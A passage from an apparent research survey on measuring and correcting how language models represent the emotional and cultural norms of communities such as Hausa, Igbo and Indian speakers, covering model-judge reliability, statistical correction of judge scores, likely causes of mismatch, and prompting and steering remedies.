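Chorna suggests that judges give higher scores for coherence, politeness and following instructions, while people give them for natural phrasing. This could explain why the judges scored the Ukrainian answers generously, but not why they scored the English ones harshly. Alternatively, the judges may have counted writing in Ukrainian as cultural grounding in itself, and found no particular culture in an English message for an answer to adapt to. If so, their scores measured something different from the speaker's, and a clearer definition of cultural grounding might help.

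### A judge of Igbo explanations

The Igbo benchmark allows a similar comparison on a scale from 0 to 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 open answers by seven other models, which an Igbo linguist had also scored. The researchers left out Gemini's own answers so that it could not favour them. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* reports these results:

| Quality | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Same score | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
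|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 91% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.11 | 0.28 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural richness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Weighted kappa corrects for chance, like ordinary kappa, but treats a difference of two points as worse than a difference of one.

The low kappas for the two cultural qualities are weak evidence on their own, because the linguist gave nearly every answer a zero and kappa is unreliable when scores hardly vary. The scores themselves are more convincing. A judge that gave every answer a zero for cultural accuracy would have matched the linguist at least 94% of the time, while Gemini matched only 60%. Gemini's average score for GPT-OSS 120B was 1.11, compared with the linguist's 0.07. Gemini's own explanations were fully correct only about a quarter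 of the time on these questions, so it often lacked the knowledge to grade other models' explanations.

The two cultural rows also amount to a single piece of evidence, since the linguist's two scores never differed.

The 0.83 for language quality is impressive, but it probably overstates the judge's ability. Two of the seven models broke down in Igbo, repeating the same words or producing nonsense, and blank answers automatically scored zero. A judge can recognise such failures with little knowledge of Igbo, but subtler mistakes are harder to catch. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well more than 50 models could find grammatical errors in 30 languages, using sentences that linguists had selected for difficulty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences, as an overly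 generous judge would.

The correlation for fit to the situation is misleading, because Gemini ranked the answers almost as the linguist did but scored them 0.8 points higher on average. Even the ranking may be a poor measure of fit, since the linguist and Gemini both seem to have given higher fit scores to answers in better Igbo. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average score for fit was close to half the linguist's average for language, and Gemini's averages for the two qualities were nearly equal.

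SPLIT and the Igbo study each had only one human rater, so neither can separate a judge's failure from one person's taste. The researchers on the Igbo study plan to have two people score 100 to 200 answers to find out how much of the gap comes from the rater.

### A strict judge and a close match

A model judge can also give lower scores than native speakers do. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, native speakers of ten African languages scored samples of 100 answers, mostly higher than GPT-5.2 did. The gap was largest for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy and smaller for coherence. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may undervalue cultural and linguistic nuance.

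The speakers may also have been polite, or have read the scale differently. GPT-5.2 may have taken "flawless" in the description of a 7 literally, while a person might give a 7 to any answer with nothing obviously wrong. The answers were English explanations for people learning an African language, so the judge didn't have to assess long passages of Hausa or Zulu. The comparison shows that a judge's scores can be too high or too low, so subtracting a point from every automatic score wouldn't reliably correct them.

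*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports the best agreement between a model and a native speaker. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, in English and in machine-translated Swahili. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each English ending and its Swahili counterpart meant the same. A native speaker independently checked 200 pairs and agreed with Claude on 95% of them.

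Chance can't explain the 95% agreement. Claude called about 44% of all the pairs similar, and two unrelated raters who did so at the same rate would agree about half the time. Agreement of 95% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.9. But the task was to compare meanings, which is easier than judging whether a feeling suits the situation.

In one of the ten or so disagreements, the English ending said of an age group that "they're still learning", and the Swahili one said *ni utoto tu*, "it is just childishness". Claude called them similar, but the native speaker didn't, because *utoto* is harsher. Both endings describe immaturity, though the English is patient and the Swahili is dismissive. Claude recognized the rough meaning they share but missed the difference in emotional tone.

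Claude also labelled each ending as positive, negative or neutral. The speaker did not check these labels, though one of the study's main findings depends on them. Claude labelled 20% of Gemini's stereotyped endings neutral in English and 40% in Swahili. The researchers conclude that Gemini writes more blandly in Swahili, but Claude would also label more Swahili endings neutral if it missed the force of words like *utoto*. Claude found a much smaller shift for GPT-5.2, so its misreading of Swahili probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's change.

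Zhang and colleagues did test Claude on another task, using social media posts that people had already labelled in English. Claude's accuracy at recognising a source of stress fell from 90% on the English posts to 82% on Swahili versions made with Google Translate. Its accuracy at recognising posts about COVID fell from 96% to 92%. Poor translation may account for part of both drops, but the larger drop was on the task that depended more on reading feelings.

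Researchers can sometimes avoid the judge's weakness in a language. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, so that the judges only had to compare two English texts. This works well for checking whether the meaning survived, but not for checking tone, because a greeting that is far too casual for a Hausa father-in-law can come back as an acceptable "hello" in English.

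### Studies with more speakers

A larger human sample makes it less likely that one person's taste explains a model judge's errors. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human and 30,000 automatic evaluations of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages. People and model judges agreed fairly well when choosing the better of two answers, but less when scoring answers one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia.

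This fits the Ukrainian and Igbo results, in which judges sometimes ranked texts correctly but gave them scores that were too high or too low. Choosing between two answers requires only a correct ranking. However, the survey of 33 papers notes that these judges agreed less with people about answers that involved cultural nuance. Watts and colleagues also found that the GPT judge favoured its own model's answers.

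The judges in that study are now old, but *JuICE* (2026) tested newer ones. It used 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the main local languages. Two native speakers and two judges separately marked cultural and linguistic errors in each text. The speakers then reviewed the marks, and an error counted only if every speaker who reviewed it agreed.

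Ten models had to find these errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked contained an error. No model found more than 48% of the errors that the speakers had found themselves.

The judges were best at finding language mistakes and false facts. They were worse at connotation, the associations that a word or an object carries. One story, for example, uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate jasmine with funerals. The six best judges did worst on missing context, finding only 19% to 31% of the places where a text left out something essential.

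Better instructions helped only a little. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each kind of error, the share of errors it found rose from 34% to 39%. But the share of its marks that were correct fell from 60% to 52%.

The speakers did not find every error themselves. They marked an average of 2.3 errors per text, while the final collection has about seven, so more than half seem to have come from the two judges that helped with the marking. The speakers agreed with these additions once they saw them, though some may have been persuaded by a confident explanation. Even so, a judge that proposes errors for speakers to confirm or reject could save them time and find problems they would have overlooked.

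### Correcting a judge's scores

If speakers rate a random sample of the outputs, researchers can use it to correct the judge's average. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs and averages 3.6. Speakers rate 100 of the same outputs and average 2.7, while the judge's average on those 100 is 3.5. The judge is therefore 0.8 points too generous on the sample, and subtracting this from its overall average gives the corrected mean:

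$$3.6 - (3.5 - 2.7) = 2.8$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that its errors average out to zero over many random samples, however generous or strict the judge is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building a better judge, since researchers can remove the judge's bias afterwards.

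The speakers' own average was already unbiased, though, so what does the judge add? Rearranging the sum makes this clearer:

$$2.7 + (3.6 - 3.5) = 2.8$$

The estimate starts from 2.7, the speakers' average score for the 100 sampled outputs. The judge's average for all 1,000 outputs is 0.1 higher than its average for the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the full set, so the method adds 0.1. This is sensible if the judge tends to prefer the outputs that speakers prefer. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the judge's scores don't help predict how speakers would rate the other 900 outputs, and the adjustment only adds noise.

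The size of the gain or loss depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's scores and the speakers'. If both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and speakers rate $m$ of the $N$ outputs, the standard error of the corrected mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + (1 - 2r)\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the speakers' 100 ratings alone have a standard error of 0.10. When $r$ is 0, the correction raises this to 0.14, so the researcher would do better to discard the judge's scores. The correction helps only when $r$ is above 0.5.

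A refinement is to add only part of the judge's adjustment. When both sets of scores have the same spread, the best share is $r$ itself. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, the estimate becomes 2.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.78. With a correlation of 0, it stays at 2.7. This version can't do worse than the speakers alone if the researcher knows $r$, but with a weak judge it hardly does better:

| Correlation | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, partial correction | Speaker ratings that would be as precise |
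|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 369 |

In SPLIT, the correlation between the judges' scores and the speaker's ratings for empathy was 0.20, and the speaker also rated a tenth of the answers. By the same calculation, adding the judges' scores for all 3,000 answers would make the speaker's 300 ratings about as precise as 311. Having a second speaker rate answers for an hour would add more precision than that.

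Two studies of judges in other settings reached similar conclusions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that a corrected judge can be more precise than human ratings alone if it is accurate enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings. Calibration removed the error in the average, but the judges' scores added only a little precision.

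The correction also has to fit the model being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the human-rated sample is small, and that sharing one correction between models can make comparisons unreliable. SPLIT's Ukrainian scores for cultural grounding illustrate the second problem. The judges were 0.62 points too generous on average, but almost all of that came from two models:

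| Model | Judges | After subtracting 0.62 | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.32 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 3.31 | 2.69 | 2.16 |

The shared correction gets the overall average right but makes DeepSeek look 0.7 points worse than the speaker thought and LLaMA 0.5 points better. Each model and each language therefore needs its own speaker-rated sample. Researchers must also draw the sample at random, because if speakers rate only the short or easy outputs, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

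Correcting the model judge's scores can't make up for unrepresentative speakers, because the correction moves the judge's average towards whatever the raters think. With a single rater, it reproduces that person's taste across 1,000 outputs.

### When to use a judge

A model judge should have to qualify separately for each language and each quality. At least two speakers should rate the same random sample of about 100 outputs, and the judge should agree with each speaker about as well as the speakers agree with each other. Its scores should also correlate with the speakers' average at 0.5 or higher. Otherwise, a judge could qualify just because the speakers disagreed so much. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 100 outputs could reflect a true correlation from about 0.34 to 0.63, so a judge that barely passes needs a larger sample.

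If the judge qualifies, researchers can use it to extend the speakers' ratings, with a separate correction for each model. They should publish the speakers' average next to the corrected average. If the judge fails on a quality, they should report only the speakers' ratings for that quality.

A model that fails as a judge can still do some of the preparation. In the test with the teachers in Kano, it could remove blank answers and answers in the wrong language, and mark passages that might be rude. The teachers would still decide whether an answer sounds like a teacher whose pupil has just called him Musa.

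## Finding the cause of a mismatch and correcting it

If the teachers in Kano reject most of the model's answers about the pupil who says "Musa", a developer needs to find out why the model failed before correcting it, because the remedy depends on the cause. More training text about Hausa classrooms might help a model that was trained on almost none, but it would do little for one that has learned the custom and leaves it out of its answers.

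Five causes seem plausible, and a different experiment could isolate each:

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Too little text from or about the community | Train one copy of a model on more native text and keep everything else the same |
| Emotion words that follow their English translations | Compare which emotions the model treats as similar with speakers' own judgments |
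| Instructions translated from English | Train two copies on equally many instructions, one set translated and one written by speakers |
| Training that favours a polite, reassuring tone | Ask the same question before and after that stage of training |
| Knowledge that the model doesn't use | Ask directly about the custom it got wrong, or name the community |

### Too little text

A language model learns that miso soup is Japanese by repeatedly reading the two terms near each other. If a culture rarely comes up in the training text, the model has few such links to learn. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied this effect in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from that culture probably likes to eat or is probably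 wearing, 300 times per topic.

For every food or garment in the answers, they searched the training text for documents that mention it near the culture's name and are mostly about that culture. They then calculated

$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents that link the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents that mention the item}}$$

An item usually counted as memorised for a culture if its score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures that received it. Biryani met this threshold, but roast turkey didn't.

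By this measure, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments came from memorised links. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the training text, and none for some that appeared rarely. Otherwise, it produced generic items, such as T-shirts, or items from another culture, such as the kimono for Koreans.

This is good evidence that scarce text is correlated with generic answers, but it comes from one small model and concerns food and clothing. Li and colleagues also counted mentions of a culture regardless of who wrote them. An English travel article about a Hausa wedding would count as much as the bride's account, though the two could lead a model to describe her feelings very differently.

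*Through the Prism of Culture* (2025), a study of Indian subcultures, attributes weaker answers in regional languages to a lack of training data in those languages, but it didn't test this by adding data and checking whether the answers improved.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did run such an experiment, in Danish, a mid-resource language. Danes judged the answers of three models, all of which started from Llama 2 7B:

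| Starting point | Translated instructions | Native Danish text | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | yes | no | 13.9% |
| Chat model | yes | no | 15.0% |
| Base model (the result is called SnakModel) | yes | yes | 42.4% |

The native text probably caused the 28.5-point rise, because it is the only difference between SnakModel and the model in the top row. If the models received equal shares of the 1,038 judgments, the margin of error is about 6 points, or somewhat more because each of the 63 people gave many judgments.

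Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of the language, so better grammar can't explain much of the improvement. The gains were larger for norms and everyday life than for trivia, geography and politics. That is encouraging for correcting how models represent emotional norms, although most participants asked for information about Denmark and few asked the models to deal with a social dilemma.

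Some of the gain may have come from having more Danish text of any kind. Even translated American news might have made it easier for the model to express in Danish what it had learned in English. Training a fourth model on the same amount of translated text would show how much of the gain depended on Danes having written the text. SnakModel also still failed more than half the time, and adding text is hardest for the communities that most need it because they have little text available.

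### Emotion words that follow English

Models that learn many languages at once tend to represent a word and its translations in similar ways. This helps them apply in Hausa what they learned in English. But if a model treats *kunya* as simply the Hausa word for "shame", it misses the modesty and deference that Hausa speakers associate with the word.

Havaldar and colleagues looked for this effect in XLM-RoBERTa, a model that turns text into vectors but isn't a chatbot. They compared the distances between emotions, because each model has its own scale and the vectors of two models can't be compared directly.

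In their illustration, an English-only model places joy at distances of 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 from four other emotions. The multilingual model gives 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25. The numbers are different, but joy is close to happiness and far from anger in both models, and the two lists have a correlation of 0.83. The full test used 271 emotion words, so each word had 270 distances. The similarity of two models, or of two languages, is the average correlation:

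$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{271}\sum_{e}\text{corr}\big(d_A(e),\, d_B(e)\big)$$

Here $d_A(e)$ is the list of distances from emotion $e$ to all the others in model or language $A$, and $d_B(e)$ is the same list in $B$. These were the results for three languages:

| Language | Similarity to English, separate models | Similarity to English, shared model | Similarity between the language's own model and the shared one |
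|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

All three languages became much more like English in the shared model. Most of the change seems to have been in the other languages rather than in English, because the English words kept a similarity of 0.76 to those in the English-only model, about twice the figure for any of the other languages.

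How much they moved is less certain. The single-language models came from different teams and learned from different kinds of text, so culture doesn't explain all of the low similarity between them. Two separately trained Spanish models would probably not agree perfectly either, and comparing them would provide a baseline. The similarity scores also depend on the distance measure. With cosine distance, the similarity of Spanish to English in separate models was −0.22 instead of 0.22, although it still rose to 0.65 in the shared model.

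The word list is also biased toward English. Havaldar and colleagues machine-translated it from English emotion words, so it could not include an emotion with no English name, and the 271 English words became only 210 different Chinese ones. Some similarity to English may be correct, since Spanish speakers presumably also find joy closer to happiness than to anger. To show that the shared model had become less accurate, researchers would need speakers' own judgments of which emotions are alike.

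Newer evidence about a chat model is mixed. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 1,628 sentences about African and Western places, foods and languages, translated into nine African languages and three others. For each language, they subtracted the model's average internal state for the Western sentences from its average for the African ones, which gave a direction representing the contrast between Africa and the West. They then measured the angle between two languages' directions. An angle of 0° means the model represents the contrast identically in both languages, and 90° means the directions are unrelated.

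In one of the middle layers, where the language groups differed greatly, the angle to English was 26° for Danish but 69° for Hausa and 76° for Yoruba. The African languages were closer to one another, with an average similarity corresponding to an angle of about 42°, compared with about 70° between them and the three other languages. Gemma evidently doesn't process Hausa as English with different labels, at least at that depth. By the last layer, most of the difference between the groups had disappeared.

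But Said and Shock studied places and foods, and emotions may behave differently. No independent speakers checked the machine translations, and some of the original English sentences were odd. For example, the same template described both Bamako and couscous as situated in a distinctive physical environment. Based on these two studies, the pull towards English is well supported for emotion words in an older type of model and four high-resource languages, but is only a reasonable suspicion for emotions in current chat models.

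Researchers could run a simpler test without access to the model's internal states. They could ask Hausa speakers, English speakers and the model to rate how similar pairs of emotions are, with the model answering in Hausa. If the model's ratings were closer to the English speakers' than to the Hausa speakers', it would be using Hausa emotion words with meanings closer to English.

### Instructions translated from English

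After a model has learned from general text, developers train it on example requests with good answers. Writing thousands of examples in Hindi or Hausa is expensive, so many developers translate English ones. But a translated request for a Thanksgiving menu is still about Thanksgiving, and the translated answer still reflects an American idea of how a helpful person sounds.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for India with six global ones. At least three of the Indian models learned from machine-translated instructions. For four of the six, the researchers could also test the global model from which the developers had started:

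| Global model | Indian model built on it | Questions about Indian culture answered correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% |

On a test of etiquette, Sarvam-M's accuracy on Indian norms was 35%, compared with 61% for Mistral, the model it came from. One question described a dinner guest in India who passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly classified this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

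The test had only 29 Indian questions, so the 26-point drop amounts to seven or eight questions. Sarvam-M gained 4 points on American norms, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely. It may have started answering "yes" more often, which would lower its score on Indian norms if "no" was more often the right answer there.

The Indian models did no better on values. The researchers asked them World Values Survey questions in English without mentioning India. Americans' average answers were closer to Indians' than any of these models' answers were. On a separate survey question, 30% of Indians said military rule would be a very good way to govern and 17% said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", the answer 63% of Americans chose.

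Agarwal and colleagues hypothesise that adding a small amount of translated Indian text can't offset a much larger amount of Western text. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the translated instructions, because the Indian models also differ in size, languages and starting point. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion.

In the Danish experiment, SnakModel learned from the same kind of translated instructions as the two weaker models, but Danes accepted its answers about three times as often. Translated instructions therefore didn't prevent it from benefiting from native text. They are clearly not enough to teach a culture, but whether they do harm is unproven.

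### Training that favours a reassuring tone

Most chat models are also trained to produce the answers that people prefer. If those people reward politeness and balance, a model might learn to answer that it feels "a bit puzzled but adaptable" about everything, whichever community it is asked to represent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected a similar cause when all their models overstated Americans' friendly emotions.

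The evidence for this cause is indirect. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the prompt didn't mention a country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of questions about a likely city and 32% of those about a likely name. The researchers see this as a safeguard against cultural bias. The refusals suggest that developers trained GPT-4o to be cautious, but declining to guess where someone lives is different from toning down a teacher's anger.

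Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with a model suggesting how to continue, and found a relentlessly cheerful tone. Sarvam-M described festivals that "fill my heart with joy" and food that was a "comforting bowl of happiness". GPT-4o's suggestions were similarly generic. Models from two companies may share this tone because both were trained to give pleasant answers, or because both presumably learned from travel writing and restaurant reviews.

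Open models allow a better test, because developers often also release the version from before this training. Researchers could give both versions the beginning "A pupil called me Musa, without Malam, in front of the class. I felt" and collect 50 continuations from each. Hausa speakers would then rate the strength of the emotion in each continuation without knowing which version produced it. If the earlier version's continuations often described feeling insulted and the finished version's described mild surprise, the later training would be responsible. To tell whether training on instructions or on people's preferences caused the change, researchers would need developers to supply a version from between those two stages.

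### Knowledge the model doesn't use

Bhagat and colleagues had Indian readers mark mistakes in model-written stories. The readers found thousands, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models had lacked the knowledge to avoid them. GPT-4.1 turned the marked mistakes into separate questions, which 61 people checked and corrected. For example, one story had placed a statue at the Polo Ground, so a question asks where in Manipur that statue stands. The question bank, TALES-QA, has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in 13 Indian languages.

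The six models that had written the stories answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly and 59.8% of the non-English ones. These averages include questions about other models' mistakes, but they were almost the same, about 76% and 60%, when each model answered only questions about its own. So in English, a model could usually give the right answer about something it had got wrong in a story. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes don't come from a lack of knowledge.

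Random guessing can't explain such scores. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions make up 43% of the English set, and guessing on all of them would give a total score of only about 15%. But a direct question contains a hint. For example, one question asks which of three Odia dishes people typically don't serve at wedding feasts, which reveals that one of them is unsuitable. A model writing a wedding scene has to think of that possibility by itself. Other questions ask which sentence is a cliché, which is partly a matter of taste.

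The 17-point gap between English and the Indian languages is also hard to interpret, because the questions come from different stories and only 28% of the Indian-language questions are multiple choice. Missing knowledge or poor language skills seem the better explanation for the weakest model, Aya 32B, which answered just 36.5% of the questions about its own mistakes in Indian languages.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that models lack the knowledge behind their choices. The models it tested did far better at choosing the right option than at explaining the custom.

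Both findings make sense if a model can learn something well enough to pick the right option but not to explain it. TALES-QA falls between these two tasks. About half of its English questions require a one-word answer, and recalling a word in response to a specific question takes more than recognition but is much easier than explaining a ritual. Writing a story is harder in another way, since nothing in the prompt points to the custom.

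Researchers could find where a model fails by testing the same custom in four ways. The model would choose the correct statement about the custom, answer a short question about it, write a scene in which it matters, and write the scene again with the custom stated in the prompt. A model that fails only when writing the scene unaided has knowledge it doesn't use. If it still gets the scene wrong with the custom in the prompt, supplying the knowledge isn't enough to correct the error.

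Agarwal and colleagues' etiquette test includes a version of that last step. Each question has three versions. One names only the country, one adds a value such as hygiene in dining, and one states the rule. The Indian models averaged 38.6% on Indian norms when the question named only the country and 43.5% when it added the value, while guessing would give 33%. Gajendra and Airavata stayed near the guessing rate even when the question stated the rule. More knowledge of India would not have helped these two much, because they couldn't apply a norm they were given.

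The quickest way to test whether a model has knowledge about a community that it isn't using is to name the community in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They then tested seven models in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali, using questions that offered one American answer and one local answer. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points compared with asking in the local language alone, and by 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali.

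Unused knowledge does not explain all of this difference. The questions that named the country were in English and the others were in the local language, so a model with poor Bengali would show a large gap anyway. A model given "I live in Bangladesh" can also reject "George" as a likely name without knowing much about the country.

For Gemma 2 9B, the model the researchers studied most closely, naming the country raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 100%. On questions about customs, from the test CulturalBench, the share rose only from 75% to 86%. Models therefore do have knowledge they don't use unless the country is named, but they seem to have less of it about customs than about names and places.

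### Adding guidance to the prompt

If a model has knowledge it doesn't use, a better prompt should bring some of it out. Liu and colleagues tried this with 462 Reddit posts by people in distress whose troubles involved Arab, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters replied to them as ordinary Reddit users or with one of four kinds of help. An automatic judge, o3-mini, scored the replies for cultural awareness from 1 to 5:

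| Instructions to the model | Aya | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Play someone from the same culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow guidelines for counselling across cultures | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Use cultural signals marked in the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Use all three kinds of help | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

The cultural signals are the most useful of these for finding the cause of a mismatch. People from each culture had marked the passages in a post that reflect their culture's values, norms or concepts, and the researchers added these marks to the prompt. The marks contain little information that wasn't already in the post. If they improve a reply, the model could use the cultural details but didn't do so without the marks.

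Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone is not enough, and the combined prompt scored highest on average for all three models. They also claim that role-play did worse than the guidelines or the marks, which is true of Aya and Qwen but not of Llama. Despite its higher average scores, the combined prompt slightly lowered Llama's score on German posts and left Qwen's almost unchanged.

These scores may overstate the benefit of the guidelines, because Liu and colleagues took both the guidelines and the judge's criteria from one counselling inventory. A reply could score well by mentioning points that the inventory lists for counsellors to consider. The human ratings are more convincing. Two people from each culture compared the replies, and a prompt that included the marks won on cultural awareness for every combination of model and culture. The combined prompt won in eight cases and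 the marks alone won in the other four.

With real users, though, nobody from the community will have marked up the message first. A developer would have to train a model to find such signals, and that model might miss the same ones the chatbot misses.

Telling a model who the user is can replace one misrepresentation with another. In the writing study by Agarwal and colleagues, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, and proposed a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the prompt identified the user as Indian, all the first suggestions were Indian, but the model described them as a tourist brochure would, with phrases like "spices that tell a story".

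The extra sentence also made little difference to the finished essays. Their average similarity to essays that Indians had written without help was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M plus the extra sentence. The researchers don't report how similar the unaided essays were to one another, so it's unclear how far any of the models pulled the writers away from their usual style.

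### Steering the model from inside

Developers can also change a model's internal state directly while it writes. To make a steering vector for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded Gemma's internal state for questions with and without "I live in Turkey", averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. During writing, they added the result to the model's state at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{with country}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without country}})$$

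Here $h$ is the model's state and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector shifts it. Since the vector comes from the model's own states and the prompt adds no new facts, an improvement is evidence that the model already had at least some of the knowledge.

The vector worked best on the easy subjects. It raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 80%, but the share about customs only from 75% to 77%. Naming the country in the prompt raised the customs share to 86%. The case for steering is that it might make text less uniform than naming the country does. Veselovsky and colleagues had Gemma write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. In Turkish, the average similarity between stories from the same prompt was 0.396 with neither method, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 when the prompt named the country. Automatic judges also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful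 to the culture than those from prompts that named the country, but no readers from these cultures checked the ratings.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a more selective method. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, to find features that respond to particular cultures. One feature responded to olives and olive oil, and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They then strengthened the features typical of one country and compared the steered text with text from a prompt that named the country. In their best configuration, with Gemma 2 9B, two automatic judges preferred the steered text in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. The rest were ties.

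These wins are probably somewhat inflated. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered text scored higher than text from a prompt naming the country. They probably chose it using the same writing prompts as in the comparison, which would mean they partly selected for the result they reported.

The method's results also varied by country. Steered text won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only five for Egypt, where it lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steered text won 13 and lost five. The researchers suggest the model needs the name to identify the culture before steering can strengthen it, but they don't know why. Egypt was the only African country among the 22 they tested.

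Said and Shock tried steering for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. They asked Gemma 4 31B to complete a sentence about the nickname of a national football team. Without steering, it named Australia's Socceroos. It named the Super Eagles when steered towards Nigeria and the Black Stars when steered towards Ghana. Across 40 prompts, an automatic judge or a list of typical words linked 89% of the answers to Nigeria when the researchers steered towards it, compared with 8% when they steered in random directions.

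Steering strongly affected which country appeared in the text, but that isn't yet evidence of better representation. Said and Shock worked only in English, used no human raters and didn't compare steering with naming the country. A vector for Nigeria also can't distinguish a Hausa teacher from a Yoruba one. The scores were based on recognisable signs of a country, so a text full of football teams, flags and famous dishes would have done very well.

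### Testing the corrected model

Developers need new questions to find out whether a correction worked. If they used the question about Musa to choose the strength of a steering vector or to write guidelines, a better answer to that question is only weak evidence that the correction worked. The new questions should cover other situations that depend on the same norm, such as a young man who says his father-in-law's name at a wedding. They should also cover norms that the correction didn't target, to show whether the improvement extends beyond the examples.

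Testing the corrected model with new speakers also matters, because a model trained on text or ratings from 18 teachers may have learned those teachers' own preferences. Teachers from another town can judge whether the correction works for other speakers, as long as they don't know which answers come from the corrected model.

A direct comparison of the old and new answers is easy to analyse. Suppose 60 teachers each see a different pair, and 36 prefer the corrected answer, 16 prefer the old one and eight have no preference. If the correction had made no difference, the 52 preferences would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of

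$$\frac{\sqrt{52}}{2} \approx 3.6$$

The result of 36 is 10 above the expected 26, or about 2.8 standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The test should also include some answers by other speakers as a human baseline.

The same test should check for caricature. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too strong a push could exaggerate cultural clichés. An average rating may not reveal this, because each answer can seem acceptable alone and the exaggeration appears only when someone reads, say, 50 together. Suppose 20% of speakers mention *kunya* when they describe how they would react to the pupil, while the old model mentions it in 5% of its answers and the corrected model in 75%. The corrected model uses a real Hausa concept in a suitable situation, but its rate is now 55 percentage points from the speakers' rate, up from 15.

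Researchers can count titles, proverbs, and mentions of religion and family duty in the same way. They can also calculate the effective number of answers before and after the correction to check whether the model now portrays every Hausa teacher as having the same personality.

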